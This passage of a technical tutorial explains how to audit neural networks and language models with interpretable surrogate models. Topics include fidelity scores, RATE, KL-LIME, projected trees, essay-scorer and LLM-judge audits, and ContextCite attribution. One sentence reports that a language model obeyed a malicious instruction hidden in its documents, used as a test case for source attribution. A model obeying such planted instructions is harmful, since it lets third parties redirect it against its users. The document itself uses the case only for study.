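The researchers conclude that the model is "somewhat close to additive", apart from the interaction between longitude and latitude. That is a generous reading of 81%, since the surrogate's typical error is 44% of a standard deviation of the full model's predictions, and even 95% is imperfect by Linero's rough guide. Longitude and latitude were still the main source of error in the last residual tree, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the map was too smooth. A more detailed map might have raised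 the score without adding another interaction, but they don't report trying one.

### One region at a time

Woody and colleagues also kept the surrogate linear but fitted it separately to three parts of the state: Greater Los Angeles (Los Angeles and Orange Counties), Fresno County and the Bay Area (San Francisco and San Mateo Counties). For each area they generated 1,000 artificial tracts, got the full model's prediction for each tract, and projected the predictions onto a linear formula.

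The formulas differed considerably. In the Bay Area, income had a smaller effect on predicted prices than in the other two areas, and a larger population seemed to raise them. A single statewide weight for income averages over such differences. The linear formula fitted best in Fresno and worst in Greater Los Angeles.

The researchers then narrowed the regions further, to single counties, to San Francisco neighbourhoods of eight to twelve tracts, and finally to one tract. The scores generally rose as the regions shrank, because a smooth function is closer to linear over a smaller region. But the weights became less certain, and they varied even between neighbourhoods of San Francisco.

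Los Angeles County was an exception, scoring lower than Greater Los Angeles. The researchers suggest that the county is too sprawling for one linear formula, but sprawl can't be the full explanation because Greater Los Angeles contains the whole county. Summary $R^2$ depends on the surrogate's error relative to the variance of the predictions within the region. Narrowing the region can reduce both, and the score falls if the variance shrinks by a larger proportion than the error.

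The function $f = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly over the region, shows what can happen:

| Region | Linear surrogate's $R^2$ | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ to $1$ | 0% | 0.30 |
| $0$ to $1$ | 94% | 0.07 |
| $-0.1$ to $0.1$ | 0% | 0.003 |

In the narrowest region the surrogate is off by only 0.003, but it scores zero because there is almost no variation to explain. Similarly, Orange County may add price differences that a linear formula captures easily, so leaving it out lowers the score. An auditor who compares regions should therefore report the typical gap as well as the percentage.

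The artificial tracts are another reason for caution. The researchers spread the tracts evenly over each area and drew the other inputs from a normal distribution fitted to the whole metropolitan area, so a tract in a poor neighbourhood could receive the income of a rich one. The local formulas describe how the model responds to these artificial tracts, some of which may not resemble any real place.

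### A low additive score as a measure of interaction

If an additive surrogate with flexible curves explains 70% of the variance in the full model's predictions, the other 30% is a natural measure of how much the model's inputs interact. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of methods for tuning models, defines interaction strength as the fraction of variance that the inputs' separate effects can't explain. In the earlier example $3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_2x_3$, curves can't improve on the linear surrogate's 71%, because all of the missing 29% comes from the product. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) similarly notes that if separate effects and pairwise interactions together explain nearly everything, interactions among three or more inputs are negligible.

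Linero, Murray and Bose (2026) apply the measure to a model of the 2016 US presidential election in *Bayesian Additive Distribution Regression*. They had census data on almost 10 million individuals in 979 areas, but vote totals only for whole areas. Their model scores each person on seven characteristics, including age, sex, race and income, then averages the scores within each area to predict the gap between the Democratic and Republican vote shares. An additive surrogate for the individual scores had a summary $R^2$ of only about 30%. They read this as a sign of strong interactions, and the most important feature in the model did combine age with sex.

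A low score is also a reason to distrust the surrogate's curves. Linero and colleagues suspect that the additive surrogate's curve for age was bent because the surrogate fit poorly. By contrast, the depression model in *A Unified Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Ordinal, Survival, and Density Regression* has a high additive score and weak interactions.

When inputs are correlated, however, a high additive score can hide an interaction. Hu and colleagues give the example $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, their product is nearly $x_1^2$, which a curve in $x_1$ can reproduce. For standard normal inputs, we can work out how much variance the best additive surrogate misses:

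| Correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Variance missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 1.5% |

The formula contains the same interaction in every row. An auditor who can query the model freely can avoid the problem by drawing each input independently, although some of the cases will be unrealistic.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) prove in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* that if inputs are either on or off and are drawn independently, the shortfall measures interaction exactly. Their inputs are features inside language models, which they extract with sparse autoencoders that break a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. In one experiment, they steered Llama-3.1 8B with random combinations of 16 features and measured the effect on its answers to 1,400 exam questions. On combinations they had not used for fitting, an additive surrogate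 missed 64% of the variance. Adding every pair of features reduced this to 39%. Part of the remainder is estimation error, because they fitted the surrogates to a limited number of combinations.

### Deciding when to stop

Each gain in fidelity makes the explanation longer. In the steering experiment, adding the pairs increased the number of coefficients from 17 to 137. In the California case, the linear surrogate has six coefficients, counting the constant, and the additive one has up to 46. These counts exaggerate how hard curves are to read, since a reader can take in a plotted curve at a glance. Interactions are harder to read, because a surface has to be drawn as a map and a three-way interaction as a series of maps. Few people could check a surrogate with 128 terms, such as a language model can write during an audit. Local surrogates keep each formula short, but the reader has to compare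 several of them and know where each one applies.

Woody and colleagues let the end user judge whether a surrogate is good enough. Linero says the balance between accuracy and interpretability should be settled mainly with stakeholders. For the health survey of 8,000 people, he chose a surrogate with curves for age, body mass index and income, plus interactions between age and each of the other two. Its overall summary $R^2$ was above 98%, although the values for individual posterior draws centred on about 96%.

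He based his decision on both the score and the residual tree. In the tree, the misfit was largest among white respondents with low incomes, whose health the surrogate rated 0.036 points too high on average. He considered the surrogate adequate because this misfit was small compared with the model's own errors in predicting people's answers, which had a standard deviation of about 1. He noted that he could have added an interaction between income and race.

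That is a reasonable place to stop for a general description of what predicts health. But a regulator who wanted to know whether the model treats racial groups differently would need the interaction he left out, however little it added to the score. The people who will rely on an audit should therefore say beforehand which groups and inputs matter to them and how large an error they can accept, in the units of the model's output. Otherwise the auditor can stop the loop at whichever surrogate looks acceptable.

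## Applying the projection to neural networks

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The projection uses only the model's predictions, so the same formulas apply to a network. But training usually produces a single set of weights, so the auditor has one function to project instead of a set of posterior draws.

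Projecting that function gives one surrogate and one summary $R^2$. These still support a definite claim, for example, that a formula with five inputs reproduces 93% of the variance in this network's log-odds over a hospital's patients. The only uncertainty in that claim comes from which patients the auditor sampled, and the auditor can reduce it with more queries. But the auditor can't tell from a single projection whether a weight reflects strong evidence in the training data, or whether it would have been different if the developers had trained the network again.

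### Substitutes for a posterior

To put a range on the surrogate's weights, the auditor needs several versions of the network. These are the usual sources:

| Source | What differs between versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Starting weights and training order, plus the data if each network gets its own resample | Architecture and training settings |
| Dropout | Which units are off | The trained weights |
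| Bayesian last layer | Weights of the output layer | All earlier layers |
| Bell curve around the trained weights | All the weights, within a small region | The solution that training found |

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Dropout switches off random units during training, and leaving it on at prediction time makes the output vary from query to query. A bell curve over the weights can come from a Laplace approximation, which is narrow in directions where moving the weights would quickly worsen the fit. It can also be fitted to the weights the network passed through late in training. All of these methods need more than query access, because they involve retraining the network or working with its weights.

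*Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes dropout and ensembles as heuristic approximations. Dropout doesn't capture the full posterior, and the spread of an ensemble reflects the diversity of its members rather than posterior probabilities. A 95% range from either one may therefore cover much more or much less than 95%. A Bayesian last layer expresses uncertainty only about how to combine the features that the earlier layers compute, so if those layers don't use an input, none of the draws will use it either.

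The range of weights across retrained networks shows how much the weight depends on the training run, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust the training procedure. None of these ranges is an error bar on the network already in use. Suppose five retrained stroke networks project to weights for age between 0.47 and 0.58 per decade, and the hospital's own network projects to 0.52. The hospital network's weight on this audit sample is 0.52 regardless of the other five results. If the hospital's product averages the five networks, the auditor should project the average.

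### RATE, a ranking for Bayesian networks

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin et al., 2020) uses a Bayesian last layer to rank a network's inputs. It adapts RATE ("relative centrality"), which Lorin Crawford and colleagues published in 2019 for Gaussian processes.

1. Train the network with ordinary weights in the hidden layers and a probability distribution over the output layer's weights. Each output weight gets its own normal distribution, independent of the others, with means $m$ and variances on the diagonal of $V$.
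2. Work out the distribution of the logits, the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome these are log-odds. If $H$ holds the last hidden layer's outputs, with one row per case, and $b$ is a constant term, the logits are
$$f \sim \mathcal{N}(Hm + b,\; HVH^\top).$$
3. Project the logits onto the inputs. This gives each input an *effect size analogue* $\tilde\beta_j$, a stand-in for the coefficient it would have in a linear regression. Since $f$ is normally distributed, so are the $\tilde\beta_j$.
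4. Score each input by how much the distribution of the other effects would change if its own effect were zero:
$$\mathrm{KLD}_j = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p(\tilde\beta_{-j}) \,\big\|\, p(\tilde\beta_{-j} \mid \tilde\beta_j = 0)\right).$$
Dividing by the sum over all inputs turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

The 2019 version used least squares for the projection, but least-squares weights become unstable when inputs are nearly identical, as neighbouring pixels often are. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues therefore replaced them with covariances, $\tilde\beta_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, f)$. If an input has variance 1, its covariance is the weight it would get as the surrogate's only input. For the earlier model $2x_1 + x_2$, with a correlation of 0.5, least squares on both inputs returns 2 and 1, while the covariances are 2.5 and 2. If the model were $2x_1$, the unused $x_2$ would still have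 an effect size of 1. The effect sizes are now more stable, but they no longer distinguish an input the network uses from one that merely correlates with such an input.

The score itself is easier to understand after some algebra. With normal distributions and many inputs, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues keep only the main term of the divergence, which works out to

$$\mathrm{KLD}_j \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu_j^2}{\omega_j}\cdot\frac{\rho_j^2}{1-\rho_j^2}.$$

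Here $\mu_j$ and $\omega_j$ are the posterior mean and variance of $\tilde\beta_j$, and $\rho_j^2$ is the share of that variance that the other effects can predict. If the two effects have means of 2.5 and 2, standard deviations of 0.5 and a posterior correlation of 0.6, their scores are about 7.0 and 4.5, or 61% and 39% of the total.

An input scores highly when its effect is large compared with its uncertainty and also varies with the other effects from draw to draw. An effect that varied independently of all the others would score zero, however large it was. This is unlikely in a network, because inputs share hidden units, but it makes RATE a strange measure of reliance. Complete dependence is also a problem. If the last hidden layer has 16 units and there are 100 inputs, 16 random weights determine all 100 effects. Each effect is then usually an exact combination of the others, so $\rho_j^2$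 is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The scores then depend on how the software handles the division by zero.

### How RATE compared with tree-based surrogates

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues simulated data with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the outcome. Ten of the 30 had only separate effects. The other 20 formed two groups of ten, and each input in one group also interacted with each input in the other. Separate effects and interactions each explained 30% of the variance, and noise explained the remaining 40%. They used between 3,000 and 100,000 observations, 70% of them for training. The network had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 units.

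The table compares RATE with two tree-based surrogates fitted to the network's average predictions. A random forest averages many decision trees grown independently, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining error. Both rank inputs by how much splitting on them improves the fit. Each figure is the chance that a relevant input ranks above an irrelevant one, given as the median over 25 simulated datasets. Random ranking would give 0.5.

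| Outcome and observations | RATE | Boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Yes-or-no, 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yes-or-no, 30,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Boosting did as well as RATE or slightly better, but it took roughly a hundred times as long. Much of that time probably went to a cross-validated search over 30 random combinations of settings. An outside auditor may still prefer boosting because it works on any network the auditor can query, while this form of RATE requires a network trained from the start with a Bayesian last layer.

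The simulation has two weaknesses as a test of an audit method. First, it compares each ranking with the formula that generated the data, not with what the network learned. With 3,000 yes-or-no outcomes the network predicted poorly, so a score of 0.53 doesn't show that the rankings misdescribed it. Second, every interacting input also had a separate effect, so the simulation could not test whether the covariance projection detects an input that acts only through a product. The projection would miss such an input when the inputs are independent and centred, because it is linear.

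Their tests on real data come closer to measuring reliance. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, shuffled the pixels that each method ranked highest, and measured how fast the network's accuracy fell. Rankings based on the network's gradients (how fast its output changes with each pixel) did best for telling zeros from ones, and boosting did worst. For telling odd digits from even ones, the simplest gradient ranking was again among the best, along with RATE and boosting.

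The data were 50,000 film reviews, each described by how often each of 1,000 words appeared. On new reviews, the random forest reproduced only about 40% of the variance in the network's predicted probabilities, compared with about 80% for boosting. The forest also gave 918 of the words zero importance. An auditor who had looked only at its ranking would have mistaken the forest's poor fit for a property of the network. A surrogate's importance scores are therefore useful only after checking how well it reproduces the network's predictions.

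The paper also ranked groups of inputs. In data on about 2,000 mice, it analyzed 3,749 genes and called a gene significant for body mass if its share exceeded 1/3,749, which is the average share. Unless every gene scored exactly the same, some would pass this threshold even in a network trained on pure noise, so finding more "significant" genes than the other methods did is weak evidence for RATE.

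Ish-Horowicz and colleagues suggested extending RATE to networks that are already trained, using draws from a Laplace approximation or from the network's weights late in training. They also found RATE hard to run with more than about 10,000 inputs. RATE only ranks inputs, so an auditor who wants a readable surrogate with a fidelity score needs a different projection.

### Single predictions and trees

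*Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* describes KL-LIME, which projects a network's predictions in the neighbourhood of one case. The 2018 demonstration used a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s with about 99.2% accuracy. To explain one image, KL-LIME makes 1,000 copies with random pixels blanked out and takes 100 draws from the network using dropout. It then projects each draw onto an L1-penalised logistic regression whose inputs record which pixels remain.

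For an 8 that the network had mistaken for a 3, the surrogate's relative explanatory power levelled off at about 0.85 as it used more pixels. The surrogate could use every pixel that varied between copies, so the 15% shortfall must be due to its linear form. The weights on the left side of the upper loop pushed the prediction towards 8, as one would expect, while those on parts of the right side pushed it towards 3. The variation between draws was largest on the left of the upper loop. These explanations cover two chosen mistakes and do not test the method. They also describe how the network responds to partly erased digits, which may never occur in use.

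*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) repeated the 3-versus-8 exercise at two stages of training. Early on, the upper loop indicated a 3 in some draws and an 8 in others. After full training, most effects had the same direction across draws and differed mainly in size. A single projection of the early network would have given each pixel a definite weight and hidden the variation between draws.

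Their main experiments projected full models onto decision trees. In each leaf, one of the final groups into which a tree sorts the cases, the tree predicts the average of the full model's predictions. The algorithm grows a large tree, then prunes it to minimise

$$\log \hat\sigma^2 + \alpha b,$$

where $b$ is the number of leaves, $\alpha$ sets the price of each leaf, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the full model's average noise variance plus the average squared gap between the two models. The full models here were Gaussian processes and sums of Bayesian regression trees, not neural networks, though the same calculation would work for a network.

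Averaged over 50 runs, projected trees predicted new outcomes better than trees of the same size fitted directly to the data in all but one combination of dataset and size. The differences were clear only once the trees had a reasonable number of leaves. This supports using projection to build a small predictor, but the comparison doesn't measure fidelity.

Afrabandpey and colleagues also describe their trees as more stable, but the evidence is thin. They resampled the data ten times and measured how much the resulting trees differed. On the body-fat data, the average difference was 0.62 for projected trees and 0.71 for direct ones. On the other five datasets, the two methods were indistinguishable. Because the trees varied this much under both methods, an auditor shouldn't attach much meaning to the exact splits in one tree. Refitting the tree on several audit samples would show which splits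 persist.

Small projected trees were compared with LIME for single predictions. On Boston house prices, the trees used about two inputs on average and had a squared error of 2.94 against the full model, while LIME with two inputs had 4.86. With three inputs, LIME's error fell to 2.48, lower than that of the trees.

### A mixture of readable rules

A surrogate can be built from components other than raw inputs. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, projected a network onto a list of readable rules. One of their tasks is the number game. A hidden program produces some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and a player who has seen a few of them judges which others it would produce. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, most people would accept 20 but not 53.

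The researchers first trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model that weighs 5,084 possible rules, such as "even", "multiple of 8" or "between 52 and 60". They then trained it further on people's answers. To see which rules its answers now resembled, they approximated its probability of saying yes to a number $x$ by

$$g(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\sum_h w_h \mathbf{1}[h(x)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

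where $\mathbf{1}[h(x)]$ is 1 if rule $h$ allows $x$ and 0 if not. The weights $w_h$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the answer that the surrogate treats as a coin flip. The fit minimises the average KL divergence from the network to $g$ over all 100 numbers, plus a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{x=1}^{100} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(f(x)\,\|\,g(x)\right) - \eta \sum_h w_h \log w_h.$$

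The entropy penalty is zero when one rule has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out. With the researchers' setting of $\eta = 0.005$, the penalty for ten equally weighted rules is 0.0115, so extra rules have to improve the fit enough to offset it. An L1 penalty would not favor fewer rules, because the weights always add up to 1 and the penalty would be constant.

Given the numbers 8, 80 and 48, the original Bayesian model put 89% of its weight on "multiples of 8". The surrogate for the 30-million-parameter network trained on people's answers gave that rule 26%, "ending in 8" 24% and "even" 17%.

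Lake and colleagues checked the method on the network before it learned from people, when it was still a close copy of the Bayesian model. On new sets of numbers, the network's answers correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997. They generated 1,600 sets of examples from known rules and counted a rule as recovered if it received the largest weight. The method recovered 97.1% of the mathematical rules but only 1.9% of the intervals. The low figure was expected, since "between 52 and 60" and "between 51 and 60" allow almost the same numbers. As with correlated inputs, many surrogates fit equally well, so an auditor could report the approximate interval but not its exact ends.

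The 97.1% comes from favourable cases, because the researchers kept only examples from which the Bayesian model itself could identify the rule. In a similar test with logical rules about coloured shapes, recovery was 99.2%, but the candidates were a limited set of simple rules, while the model allows an unlimited number.

In both tests the true rule was on the list. Further training may have given the network behavior that matches no listed rule, and Lake and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss this. Some rule will always get the largest weight, even if none fits well. An auditor who uses this approach should therefore report $\varepsilon$ and the remaining divergence alongside the rules.

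### Networks that show which inputs they use

Developers can also avoid needing a surrogate by building a network whose use of inputs is visible. Høyheim and colleagues give every weight a probability of being included, and let each input connect directly to any layer. After training, they delete every weight whose inclusion probability is below one half. If no *active path*, a chain of remaining weights, connects an input to the output of the pruned network, that input provably cannot affect the output. No number of queries to a black box could establish this. On the full set of handwritten digits, a version with 935 weights reached 97% accuracy.

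A network whose units replace negative values with zero is exactly linear in a small region around almost any case. The weights of that linear formula are the network's gradients, so an auditor with access to them can get an exact local explanation without fitting a surrogate. This explanation holds only until some unit switches on or off, which may happen after a tiny change in the inputs.

Functional-ANOVA networks build the output as a sum of components that each use only a few inputs. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) samples which inputs each component uses from a posterior, so it can find interactions among three or more inputs. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) instead learns the components with ordinary gradient training, which suits larger datasets. SCAN predicted at least as well as a standard neural network on eight of nine benchmark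 datasets, but boosted trees did better than SCAN on all four datasets with numerical outcomes.

These designs can help only indirectly with a network that someone has already bought. An auditor could train a functional-ANOVA network on its outputs and use that as a surrogate. The auditor could then look for interactions without a separate fit for every pair of inputs, but would still need to report a fidelity score, as with any other surrogate.

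### A recipe for auditing a network

1. Record the outputs of the whole system, including any code that rescales inputs or fills in missing values. Turn dropout off so that repeated queries give the same answer. Ask for unrounded probabilities, because one rounded to 100% has infinite log-odds. If there are several categories, either choose one comparison, such as the log-odds of one diagnosis against another, or project all the probabilities together with KL divergence.

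2. Choose between log-odds and probabilities before fitting anything. If both matter, run the audit on both and report both scores.

3. Draw the audit sample from the kind of cases the network will handle. With 10,000 cases, 6,000 could serve to fit surrogates, 2,000 to choose between them and 2,000 for the final score.

4. Start with a sparse linear surrogate and add curves, interactions or a small tree if the fit is poor. Boosted trees can help to diagnose the problem. Fit them to the network's outputs using only the inputs kept so far. If they score much higher than the readable surrogate, its form is too simple. If they also score badly, try them with all the inputs. A large improvement then means that the list is missing something, while another low score suggests that the trees need better settings or more cases.

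5. Score the chosen surrogate once on the 2,000 cases set aside. Report summary $R^2$, the typical gap in the units of the output, and the gap within each group that matters to the people relying on the audit. If predictions and gaps are roughly normal, a summary $R^2$ of 95% on 2,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

6. If the question is about the training procedure rather than one network, retrain several networks on resampled data, project each one with the same settings, and report the range of weights.

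7. Change each input on its own in a sample of real records and see whether the network's output moves. Include the inputs that the surrogate dropped.

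## Applying the projection to models that read text

A stroke model receives 25 inputs, each with the same meaning for every patient. A language model instead receives *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The fortieth token might be "because" in one essay and a comma in the next, so a weight on that position would have no consistent meaning. Before projecting such a model's predictions, the auditor has to turn each text into a fixed list of measurements, called *features*, such as the number of sentences or the share of misspelt words.

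The choice of features limits how high the surrogate can score, as does the choice of a subset of ordinary inputs. With the stroke model, the auditor can raise that limit to 100% by keeping all 25 inputs, but even a long list of text features may leave it well below 100%. A low score can mean that the model is complicated or that the auditor left something off the list.

A surrogate can also score high when the list omits an input that the model uses. When the inputs of the earlier model $2x_1 + x_2$ had a correlation of 0.5, a surrogate with only $x_1$ scored 89%. If $x_1$ were an essay's length and $x_2$ its spelling accuracy, a search over a list without spelling accuracy could not find that the model uses it.

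Testing whether a model relies on a particular feature is also harder with text. An auditor can change a patient's age and leave the other 24 inputs alone, but adding a sentence to an essay changes its length, vocabulary and average sentence length together.

### Six essay scorers and 61 features

Hemenway and Wolfe audited models that grade school essays. They had between 12,683 and 12,970 essays for each of three writing prompts, from pupils in Grades 6 and 8. Human graders had scored each essay on two traits, Expression and Conventions (grammar and correct usage). The researchers trained a separate scorer for each of the six combinations of prompt and trait, using DeBERTa, a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The scorers' agreement with the graders ranged from about 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then fitted surrogates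 to the scorers' predictions, without using the human scores.

The 61 features range from simple measurements, such as average sentence length, to composites such as "evidence strength", which combines how often the essay uses phrases that refer to the source text with its number of sentences, capped at five. Some features measure less than their names suggest. The software computes "average word frequency" from word length alone, and it counts any word of more than eight characters as sophisticated.

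| Surrogate | What it uses | $R^2$ across the six scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Averages of six groups of features, chosen in advance | 33–57% |
| Hierarchical | Averages of three to ten clusters of correlated features | 26–55% |
| Factor analysis | At most eight factors estimated from the features | 43–86% |
| Random forest | All 61 features, in 100 decision trees | 81–95% |

The first three are linear regressions, which the researchers scored on the same essays they used to fit them. They scored the forest on a held-out fifth of the essays. This difference gives the linear summaries a tiny advantage, since ten columns of random numbers would reproduce only about 0.08% of the variance over 12,700 essays.

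The study didn't test whether these scorers have a sparse summary, so the table doesn't show that they lack one. The three linear summaries are compact but not sparse, because each of their few numbers combines many features. Combining features can also destroy information. The clustering treats two features with a strong negative correlation as similar and averages them, apparently without reversing either one. Flesch Reading Ease goes up as a text gets easier and the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level goes up as it gets harder, so their average would be close to zero for almost every essay. The theory-driven readability group seems to have the same problem.

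Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't tell whether the forest did better because of nonlinearity, interactions or the information lost in averaging. Two further surrogates would have been more informative. A linear regression on all 61 separate features would have shown how much of the forest's advantage comes from nonlinearity and interactions, and a search for the best five or ten features would have shown whether a short list is enough.

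The forest's results show that the 61 features can reproduce at least 81% to 95% of the variance in the scorers' predictions, depending on the scorer. The remaining variance may come from qualities the features don't measure or from the forest's imperfections.

### Whose importance scores?

A forest of 100 trees, each up to ten questions deep, is hardly easier to read than a neural network. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore summarised it with SHAP values, which are Shapley values estimated by software. The software finds a feature's credit for one essay by replacing feature values with values from other essays and recording how the forest's prediction changes, without ever querying the DeBERTa scorer.

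The credits therefore describe the forest. If two features both largely measure essay length, the forest can split on either and predict about equally well. Retraining it with a different random seed could move credit from one to the other, even though the scorer had not changed. A high $R^2$ shows that the two models give similar scores, but they may arrive at those scores in different ways.

"Cohesion strength" received the most credit of any feature for all six scorers. It combines vocabulary overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so it may partly measure length. For each prompt, the Expression and Conventions forests shared 15 to 18 of their top 20 features.

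The researchers also checked whether the leading features matched the grading rubric. Among the 15 features with the most credit, those that matched the rubric had 90% to 95% of the credit for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. Taken at face value, the Conventions scorers hardly grade conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible explanations and say that their data can't separate them:

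- The scorers may reward generally good writing, which tends to go with good grammar.
- The grammar features may be too crude. One of them checks only certain patterns of subject–verb agreement.
- The matching of features to the rubric may be incomplete. One researcher did it, and nobody validated it independently.

Much of the contrast may come from a single decision about which features match which rubric. Cohesion strength is the leading feature for both rubrics, but it counts towards Expression and evidently not towards Conventions. The percentages therefore depend as much on the researcher's matching as on the scorers.

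### Explaining a language model's judgments

Developers often use language models as judges that compare or grade other models' answers. To find out what drives their choices, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge said which answer was better overall and, in separate queries, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

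$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big).$$

Here $d_k$ records which answer has more of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability.

The regressions predicted about 82% of the judges' choices. This is an accuracy, while the forest's 81–95% is a share of variance explained, so the two results are further apart than they look. If a judge chooses A half the time, a surrogate that gives A a probability of either 82% or 18%, and is right 82% of the time, explains only 41% of the variance in the choices.

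Asking the judge for the attributes avoids crude word counts, but it may be circular. A judge that already prefers answer A may rate A as clearer for that reason, so clarity would predict the choice without having influenced it. The researchers partly checked for this by using one common set of attribute judgments for all the judges, and the accuracy hardly changed. The fit therefore doesn't depend on each judge's own bias, but this check can't detect a bias that the judges share.

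The weights were stable, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between estimates from different halves of the data (after a standard correction for halving the sample). They differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation, and that a judge may weigh attributes differently from one question to the next.

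*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls variance explained "schematic adherence". An LLM judge scores each criterion in a rubric and gives an overall verdict. One linear regression predicts the verdict from the criterion scores, and a second adds the scores' squares and products. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two $R^2$ values. The paper quotes earlier results that range from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

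The paper attributes the shortfall to factors outside the rubric, which it measures by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. It calls this quantity a fraction of the variance, but that fraction is actually $1-R^2$. For GPT-4o-mini, the square root gives 51%, while the correct fraction is 26%.

Randomness could also explain part of the shortfall, because a language model may give different verdicts on the same text. If 40% of the variance in single verdicts is random, even a judge whose average verdict follows the rubric exactly can't score above 60%. An auditor should repeat some queries, measure how much the verdicts vary, and project the average verdict if the variation is large.

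*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) asks a model to choose between each pair of options three times and fits a logistic regression to the number of times it picks option A. The options differ on stated attributes (four in the main benchmark), so the researchers know the value of every feature. For each new case, the regression identifies the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. The paper treats this as a reconstruction of the decision, not as ground truth.

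### Making inputs by deletion

Another way to get a fixed list of inputs is to split one text into $d$ parts and delete some of them. Input $v_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is kept and 0 if it is deleted. The audit sample is a set of copies of the text with different parts deleted, and the surrogate describes how the model's output depends on which parts remain.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used this method to find which sentences in a set of documents led a language model to make a particular statement:

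1. Give the model all the documents and a question, and choose a statement from its response.
2. Delete each sentence with probability one half, and record the probability that the model would now write the same statement. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a linear surrogate with an L1 penalty.
4. Use the weight of each sentence as its score.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas ordinary least squares would need at least 99 deletions. The sparsity penalty makes this possible because most statements depend on only a few sentences. With $k$ relevant sentences out of $d$, theory suggests that the number of deletions needed grows only in proportion to $k \log d$. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to single tokens.

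Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured fidelity in two ways, neither equivalent to summary $R^2$. The first is the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's actual probabilities over new random deletions. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 get a perfect score when the true values are 1, 2 and 100. The second is how far the log-probability of the statement falls after deleting the highest-scoring sentences.

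Researchers tested the method on two models and three benchmarks, with up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 deletions, it matched or outperformed the alternatives, which included scores based on the models' attention weights and gradients. When they hid a malicious instruction in the documents and the model obeyed it, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

The linear surrogate can fail when several sentences contain the same information, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose $m$ sentences each give the answer to a question, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them remains. With random half-deletions, the best linear surrogate has

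$$R^2 = \frac{m}{2^m - 1},$$

which is 67% for two sentences, 43% for three and 16% for five. The same formula applies when the model needs all $m$ sentences together. The researchers suggest holding out a few deletions to check the surrogate before trusting its scores.

The method also took 32 times as much computation as writing the original response, and it can miss indirect effects. If a response says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the second statement, because the model could have worked it out from the first.

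### Adding interactions between words

Interactions are common in ordinary language. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are negative separately but positive together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore included combinations of words in the surrogate. Let $u_i$ be 1 if word $i$ stays and −1 if it goes. Any function of the deletions can be written as

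$$f(u) = \sum_S F_S \prod_{i \in S} u_i,$$

with one coefficient $F_S$ for every set of words $S$. If each word stays with probability one half, these products are uncorrelated. A surrogate that keeps only the sets in a collection $K$, with their exact coefficients, then has

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_{S \in K,\, S \neq \emptyset} F_S^2}{\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} F_S^2}.$$

With two duplicate sentences, for example, the function is $\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4}u_1 + \frac{1}{4}u_2 - \frac{1}{4}u_1u_2$. A linear surrogate keeps two of the three equally large non-constant terms, which gives the 67% above.

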